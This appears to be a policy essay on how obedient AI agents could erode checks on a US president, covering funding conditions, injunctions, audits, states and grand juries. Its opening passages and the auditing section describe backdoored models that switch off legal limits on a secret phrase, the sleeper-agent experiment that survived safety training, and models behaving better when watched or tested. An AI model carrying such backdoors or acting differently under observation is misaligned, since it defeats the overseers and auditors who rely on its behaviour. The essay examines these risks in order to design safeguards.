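An agent could pass every test of obedience to the law and still break the law on command. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the legal limits. Testers will not find the phrase by guessing, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 160 quadrillion four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 5,000 years.

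Safety training may not remove a hidden backdoor from a model. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the backdoor, but an agency buying a finished model would not know.

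A model may also behave better when its instructions suggest that someone is watching. The best protection is therefore to control who can alter the model and to keep a record of what went into its training. Restricting access gives bargaining power to the few engineers who have it, and makes them worth bribing, threatening or replacing. A president who wanted henchmen could buy law-following agents, let them pass certification, and then put a loyal person among those engineers.

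#### The president's authority

Finally, critics could say that a law requiring law-following AI agents would interfere with the president's constitutional power. The president has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and on a strong view of the unitary executive, that includes deciding what the laws mean within the executive branch. Suppose Congress let agencies spend money on AI agents only if the agents were designed to follow the law. An agent that refused an order the attorney general had approved would then be following someone else's reading of the law over the president's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this objection, but they want them to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

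One good argument is that Congress decides what equipment agencies may buy, and limiting equipment does not dictate how the president interprets the law. A department that could not use AI agents for a disputed order would be in the same position as every department before such agents existed. The president could still rely on his lawyers' opinion and tell a person to carry out the order, and that person could ask for the order in writing, call the inspector general or resign.

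## Checks left to Congress, courts, states and the public

A president with obedient AI agents would still face the outsiders Neustadt described, including Congress, governors and the public. But some outside checks depend on people in the executive branch. A committee that would oppose the farm-office closures may need a lease clerk to tell it about them, and a judge who forbids them needs somebody in the department to stop carrying them out.

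AI agents therefore weaken any check that works through people inside the executive branch. The president must still persuade when a check doesn't depend on those people. Outsiders can act without insiders when the president wants something they can withhold, such as a statute, an indictment or the use of a county jail. When they want to stop him from doing something he can do by himself, they usually need insiders for both information and compliance.

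### What Congress can withhold

Even if AI agents ran every agency, a president would still need Congress to pass laws, approve spending and confirm cabinet secretaries. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that from January, Trump's cabinet nominees will need at least a handful of Democratic votes, and the 12 annual spending bills will need support from both parties. Trump said before the results that he would become "Mr. Veto", then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

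The Senate's power to confirm nominees is a weaker check than it appears, because it only controls who holds an office. If agents set up by the White House decided on leases, the president could leave the department's senior posts to acting officials and lose little. The courts might limit this practice. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed director must be able to review the decisions of patent judges. If a court applied that reasoning to AI agents, a confirmed official would have to be able to overrule them.

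Congress's control of money reaches further, because the Constitution forbids Treasury payments that no law has authorized. In the Agriculture Department's yearly funding bill, Congress could bar the department from spending money to operate AI agents unless they keep a complete log and a named official has approved each type of decision they make. It could also require the department to let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, test the agents.

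Conditions like these have constrained presidents before. From 2011 Congress barred the use of defense money to bring prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Barack Obama objected but signed the bills, and the prison was still open when he left office. Since late 2014 another condition has barred the Justice Department from spending money to block states' medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants who had fully complied with state law use that condition to halt their prosecutions, which gave people outside the government a way to enforce it.

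A condition that Congress places on funding is a weaker check on quick, secret actions. In 2014 the Defense Department flew five Guantánamo prisoners to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the department had spent money illegally on the transfer, but no official faced a penalty.

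Spending limits also rely on officials who face personal penalties for breaking them. Officials who certify federal payments are personally liable for illegal ones, and anyone who knowingly and willfully spends money that Congress has not provided commits a crime. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left after a dispute over giving Elon Musk's team access to the system that pays the government's bills. If software certified payments, nobody would be personally liable for certifying illegal ones. Congress could preserve that liability by requiring a person to certify payments.

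Congress may also find it harder to cut off money for AI agents than for officials. It can close an office by refusing to pay its staff, but a department could run an openly released model at little cost on computers it already owns, and pay for it from a general account. A funding condition would therefore need to cover operating AI systems as well as buying them.

### The veto

A president can veto limits on his power, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) gave the Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and projected 251 to 268 in the House. They would need 22 to 39 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators to override a veto, so a standalone bill restricting AI agents would probably fail.

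A condition inside a funding bill has a better chance of becoming law, because a veto would also cut off money the president wants. The outcome then depends on which side can better endure a government shutdown. The 35-day shutdown of 2018–19 ended the day absences among unpaid air traffic controllers delayed flights in the Northeast. AI agents would not be absent over missed pay. An agency might argue that agents it had paid for in advance could keep working during a shutdown, and a president whose agencies kept running would have less reason to settle.

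Rozenshtein warns that the executive could narrowly interpret or ignore laws that set conditions on its use of AI, and could use classification to hide AI systems from oversight. He proposes, among other measures, that agencies need congressional authorization before deploying highly capable systems. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should approve each system for particular functions.

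Congress could not leave such approvals to a committee, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Every approval would therefore need a statute. That would be slow, but the delay would favor Congress because the agents could not run in the meantime. It would also hold up useful systems, such as one that pays disability claims faster.

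### What Congress can find out

Investigations depend on insiders much more than votes do. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Witnesses who testify have reputations to protect and can go to prison for lying under oath. Neither is true of an AI agent, and an official who supervises 400 agents might truthfully say she does not know why they chose particular offices.

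Automation would give Congress one new group of witnesses, the AI supplier's engineers. The president cannot fire them, and their employer has a business to protect. But they may know what a model can do without knowing what an agency told it to do. Anthropic was in that position with the Defense Department.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest automatic reports to Congress, which could go to designated committees in real time. If each of the 3,611 AI uses in the federal inventory sent one report a day, committees would receive about 1.3 million a year. The committees would need software to sort the reports, and whoever decided what counted as reportable would control what Congress learned from them. A president would probably claim that many of the reports were privileged, and a committee run by his own party might not read them.

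Auditing the agents may be more practical. GAO staff could send a benefits agent invented cases, including one with an instruction to stop payments to one of the president's critics, and record what it did. For secret systems, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might examine a system without revealing sensitive information. An agency could pass the audit with one version of a model and then use another, so auditors would have to check that the model files in use matched the ones they tested. Models can also behave better when they recognize a test. Auditors would also need the agency's permission, unless Congress had made access a condition of funding.

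Rozenshtein would also restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. He concedes that legislators who understand AI may still defer to the president.

### Whom a court order binds

An injunction is a court's order to do something or stop doing it. Under the federal rules it binds the parties to the case, their officers, employees, attorneys and agents (people or companies that act for a party), and anyone who knows of the order and helps them break it. A judge cannot fine or jail software, but the department that runs it has to obey. If an AI agent kept cancelling leases after a judge had forbidden it, the department would be violating the order.

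The harder question is whom a judge can pressure. Judges enforce orders through contempt, by threatening someone with fines or jail until the order is carried out, or by punishing them afterwards. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) collects immigration cases from Trump's second term in which people asked a judge to review their detention and the government did not fully obey the judge's order. A case can involve several kinds of violation. The right-hand column describes how software that tracked court orders might have helped.

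| Violation | Cases | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to file papers, or filed them late | 143 | Draft them on time for a lawyer to sign |
| Failed to release a detainee on time | 110 | Warn the jail and the court, though an officer must open the door |
| Added conditions to a release that the order did not allow | 50 | Block the form that imposes them |
| Moved a detainee out of the district despite an order | 49 | Refuse to book the transfer |
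| Failed to return a detainee's property | 49 | Track the items, though a person must hand them over |
| Deported someone despite an order | 8 | Keep the person off the passenger list |

In almost all of these cases the government eventually complied, often after a judge issued another order or threatened contempt. Judges rarely held anyone in contempt, though one in Minnesota held a government lawyer in contempt over a released man's missing identity papers. In most cases nobody identified the person responsible.

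Some of the violations probably came from overload. Reuters' *4,400 Court Rulings Tossed ICE Imprisonments Since October* found more than 700 Justice Department lawyers working on immigration cases, five of whom appeared in over 1,000 detention cases each. In New Jersey, the department admitted more than 50 violations across 547 cases and called them unintentional, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ's Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026). Pompilio and Wittes find such explanations harder to believe when they compare the cases. In one, a Minnesota judge ordered the government at 10:06 a.m. not to move a man out of the state, and it moved him at 2:10 p.m.

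Software could reduce the mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agencies could build agents that automatically comply with court orders. With such a system, the court in the Minnesota case would have entered its order in a shared register, and the agent that books transfers would have checked the register and refused to book the transfer. A New Jersey judge has asked the department what "across-the-board administrative steps" it would take to reach full compliance. A judge who had seen repeated violations might order a system like this one.

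The plan works best for simple orders about one person. Many orders are more general, such as one telling an agency to restore a program, and officials can exploit that generality. Lawfare's *The Chaos and Cruelty of DVD v. DHS* uses the term "legalistic noncompliance" for delay, overly technical readings and claims of confusion. Whoever set up the agent could build those readings into it. Forged entries in the register could also stop an agency's work, and an officer could still put a detainee in a van without checking the software.

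If officials refused to use such a system, judges would have to rely on contempt again, and AI agents make it harder to identify whom to hold in contempt. Judges could respond by ordering a department to name the official responsible for each agent before it acts. They might also pursue the supplier, since a company that kept the agents running after learning of the court's order might be found to have helped the department break it. The company could not claim the government's immunity from fines, although its lawyers would surely contest this. But the president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied an order about immigration patrols. The marshals who enforce federal court orders also work for the attorney general.

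### How far the executive has obeyed

Human officials have not always obeyed the courts either. In Trump's first 15 months back in office, district judges found that his administration had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits over policy, about one in eight of the suits in which a court had blocked a policy. These figures come from an Associated Press review, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent administrations. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases.

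The administration says it complies with lawful rulings, and it often wins on appeal. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or did both. Colorado Politics' *Appellate court slap downs in Trump cases highlight mounting tension* (2026) reported that the administration had won 25 of the 29 times the Supreme Court weighed in on a suit against it. One appeals court threw out a district judge's limits on immigration officers in Chicago because they made the judge a supervisor of the executive branch. These results support the complaint that some judges went too far, but the administration must still obey an order until a court lifts it.

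Officials can also obey a ruling while ignoring its reasoning. By February 24, 2026, 386 federal judges had ruled against the administration's policy of detaining immigrants without bond hearings and 33 had accepted it, according to a Politico count cited by Reason (2026). The policy continued because most rulings protected only the people who had sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court had sharply limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide. Reason also reported that in January 2026 the chief immigration judge told other immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, to ignore rulings by district judges in California and Massachusetts.

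An immigration judge could have decided that the courts were right and held the hearings despite the memo, at some risk to his job. AI agents told to follow the memo would have applied it to every detainee, though they could have stopped applying it just as uniformly if the government later lost in the Supreme Court.

### Action that finishes before a judge can rule

In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers to turn around planes that were taking Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. The planes flew on, and he later accused the government of bad faith, as Lawfare recounts. He found probable cause for criminal contempt, but the inquiry stalled for months on appeal.

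Deporting people takes aircraft and crews, but an AI agent could cancel 2,000 leases or freeze 100,000 benefit payments before the people affected could find a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people would often have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to win against the federal government. They ask whether Congress should let people sue for damages when agencies use AI to violate their rights.

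Judges have started to demand advance notice from the administration. Yemi reports in *Trump's DOJ faces extraordinary collapse of trust in federal courts* that Judge Ana Reyes repeatedly asked for notice before the administration made irreversible changes to a historic golf course in Washington. The administration removed hundreds of trees, saying the removal was part of an older landscaping plan. Another judge, Paula Xinis, now requires 30 days' notice in one of her cases.

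A judge can require notice only after somebody has sued. Congress could pass a law that delays when AI agents' decisions take effect for everyone, so that a cancelled lease, for example, would stay in force for another two weeks. Such delays used to happen without a law because department staff needed weeks to do the work.

The scale of an agency's AI use can also help the people who sue it. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* points out that a ruling against one unreliable AI tool could taint years of enforcement that relied on the tool. An agency that might have to reopen 100,000 cases has a strong reason to settle early.

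### Lawyers and logs

As in the Adams case, the government needs lawyers to sign its filings and answer for it in court. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted to Judge Xinis that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The department put him on leave and then dismissed him. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) lists this as a punishment for observing "the duty of candor to the court".

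Software could have written the government's brief, but a person would still have had to answer the judge's questions. The risk is that a lawyer with 1,000 cases could sign drafts without reading them closely, so the department would need only a small group of lawyers and could choose people who asked no questions. Judges can discourage this by punishing lawyers who sign false statements, and state authorities can take away their licenses.

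Courts have traditionally presumed that officials act lawfully and tell the truth. By November 2025, Just Security had counted more than 60 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them. An AI agent's log might be easier to believe than an official's sworn statement, and a judge could order the department to preserve the log at the start of a case and give the court a copy.

The government could still refuse to release an agent's logs on grounds of state secrets. Logs also show what an agent did more reliably than why, since a model's written explanation may not match what produced its decision. This matters when a case depends on motive. Judges have found Trump's orders against several law firms unconstitutional, relying partly on what he and his officials had said about the firms. An agent given only a target for cutting contracts would produce no such statements.

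### What governors can refuse

Under the anti-commandeering rule, states can refuse to carry out federal programs without Washington's approval. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local police check the backgrounds of people buying handguns, holding that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it applied the same rule to state legislatures, which Congress had forbidden to legalize sports betting.

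A state cannot obstruct federal officers, but it can decline to help them. This gives governors bargaining power because the federal government has few officers of its own. ICE has grown from 10,000 officers to 22,000, as Davis Vanguard notes, while state and local forces employ more than 700,000. If a county jail agrees to hold a prisoner until ICE arrives, a couple of officers can collect him, but if it refuses, ICE has to find him after his release. A president who wants a state's help therefore has to offer something in return.

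Automation has already taken over part of what states used to provide. Since 2013, whenever local police nationwide send an arrested person's fingerprints to the FBI, computers also check them against immigration records. Some governors tried to withdraw their states from the program, and in 2011 the federal government told them it did not need their consent. AI agents could extend the program by combining tax, travel and address records to work out where someone lives.

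Suppose, using invented numbers, that two officers need an hour to collect a person from a jail, and six officers need five hours to find and arrest him on the street. A county's refusal to hand him over then raises the work from two officer-hours to 30. If AI agents did the searching and cut the street operation to two hours, it would still take 12 officer-hours, six times as much as the jail pickup. The governor's bargaining power would shrink but not disappear as long as people make the arrests.

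The federal government's reliance on states could shrink much further for programs that consist of paperwork. States run most of the country's unemployment insurance and food aid, and the federal government could replace their clerks with software if Congress allowed it. But it would need the states' records. In 2025 the Agriculture Department demanded personal data on people who receive food aid, and a group of states sued to stop it.

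A president can also use federal money to pressure governors. In 2025 the administration tied billions of dollars in disaster relief to states' cooperation on immigration. Judge William Smith blocked the requirement, but the Department of Homeland Security then kept it in some grants, to apply if a higher court overruled him. Smith called this an attempt to "bully the states". AI agents could monitor compliance with such conditions across thousands of grants far more closely than officials can, so states would depend more on judges like Smith to block them.

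States can bring criminal charges against individual federal officers. In May 2026 Minnesota prosecutors charged an ICE agent with assault over the January shooting of a Venezuelan man, according to Executive Functions' *Immigration & Visa Policy*. ICE called the charges a political stunt. Federal officers can claim immunity for acts within their lawful duties, but a president cannot pardon state crimes, so the risk of state prosecution still gives ICE officers a reason to be careful. If an AI agent wrongly cut off someone's benefits, a state could prosecute only the people who set it up or gave it orders.

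### Citizens who refuse to indict

Of all the checks, grand juries come closest to relying purely on persuasion. Federal prosecutors generally cannot bring a felony charge unless at least 12 of a grand jury's 16 to 23 citizens find probable cause that a crime took place. The jury meets in secret, and the prosecutor chooses what it hears. John Jones, a former federal judge, said in Salon's *"Unprecedented"* (2026) that he could not recall a single refusal to indict in almost 20 years on the bench.

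In August 2025 a grand jury in Washington refused to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. That December, two grand juries in Virginia refused to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington rejected charges against six Democratic members of Congress over a video reminding soldiers that they could refuse illegal orders, according to The Week's *Grand jury rejects charging 6 Democrats for 'orders' video*. On October 27 another grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to Raw Story's *DOJ suffers humiliating defeat as grand jury rejects bid* (2026).

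*Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) counts at least 18 publicly reported refusals as of July 2026. That number alone is not extraordinary. Grand juries refused 23 times in 68,413 cases in 2007, the year with the most refusals in the last decade of published federal data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). The 2007 figure includes refusals that nobody publicized, so the two are hard to compare. The recent cases stand out because so many of the targets were the president's opponents.

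Grand juries used to refuse indictments rarely, partly because prosecutors had already dropped the weak cases. Mondaq's *Grand Juries* notes that federal prosecutors declined 22 to 26 percent of the matters referred to them between 2020 and 2023, and argues that grand juries now do some of the screening that career lawyers did. If AI agents prepared the charges, citizens on grand juries, who hear only one side of a case, would have to do even more of that screening.

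Prosecutors can also try again. If a weak case had a 30 percent chance with each grand jury, three attempts would produce an indictment about two times out of three, and software would make each attempt take less work. A trial jury would still have to convict. The man with the sandwich faced a misdemeanor charge instead, which needs no grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted him.

A president can avoid citizen juries altogether by choosing measures that need no indictment, such as tax audits, immigration detention and cancelled contracts. These are mostly paperwork, so AI agents would also make them easier to carry out.

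### Elections, strikes and the press

Elections pass the test most clearly. States and counties run them, and no presidential subordinate, human or AI, can cast the votes. A second-term president cannot run again, but his party's candidates still face voters. After Republican losses in November 2026, Trump asked advisers whether Pete Hegseth should stay as defense secretary, CBS News reported. Many voters told pollsters they wanted Congress to oversee the president more strongly, according to Khaama Press in *Democrats Win Control of US House and Senate in Midterm* (2026).

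Rozenshtein worries about what voters will know, because AI could let a White House send each voter a different message about the same scandal. The First Amendment does not limit how much the government itself may say. Trump's party lost heavily even though he dominates social media, but nobody has yet run a campaign like the one Rozenshtein describes on the scale he imagines.

Workers in private industry can put pressure on a president by striking, as when a rail or port stoppage threatens the economy. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who struck in 1981. Rebuilding the workforce took years. A president who could replace controllers with software would not face that delay, so the threat of an illegal strike would be much weaker.

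Reporters learn much of what they know about government from insiders who talk to them, which AI agents would not do. Reporters would still have public records, and AI can help search them. *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* describes how Pompilio's team built a database of disobeyed court orders. The team used Claude to write programs that searched federal court records across the country, and a person then checked every case. The first version was more than twice as long as any earlier list, and the team did not need the executive branch's cooperation to make it.

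The method finds only what is on the public record. Evidence of some of the New Jersey violations was missing even from the case records. Judges learned of those violations because one judge ordered the Justice Department to list its own failures, and its lawyers went through the files and did so.
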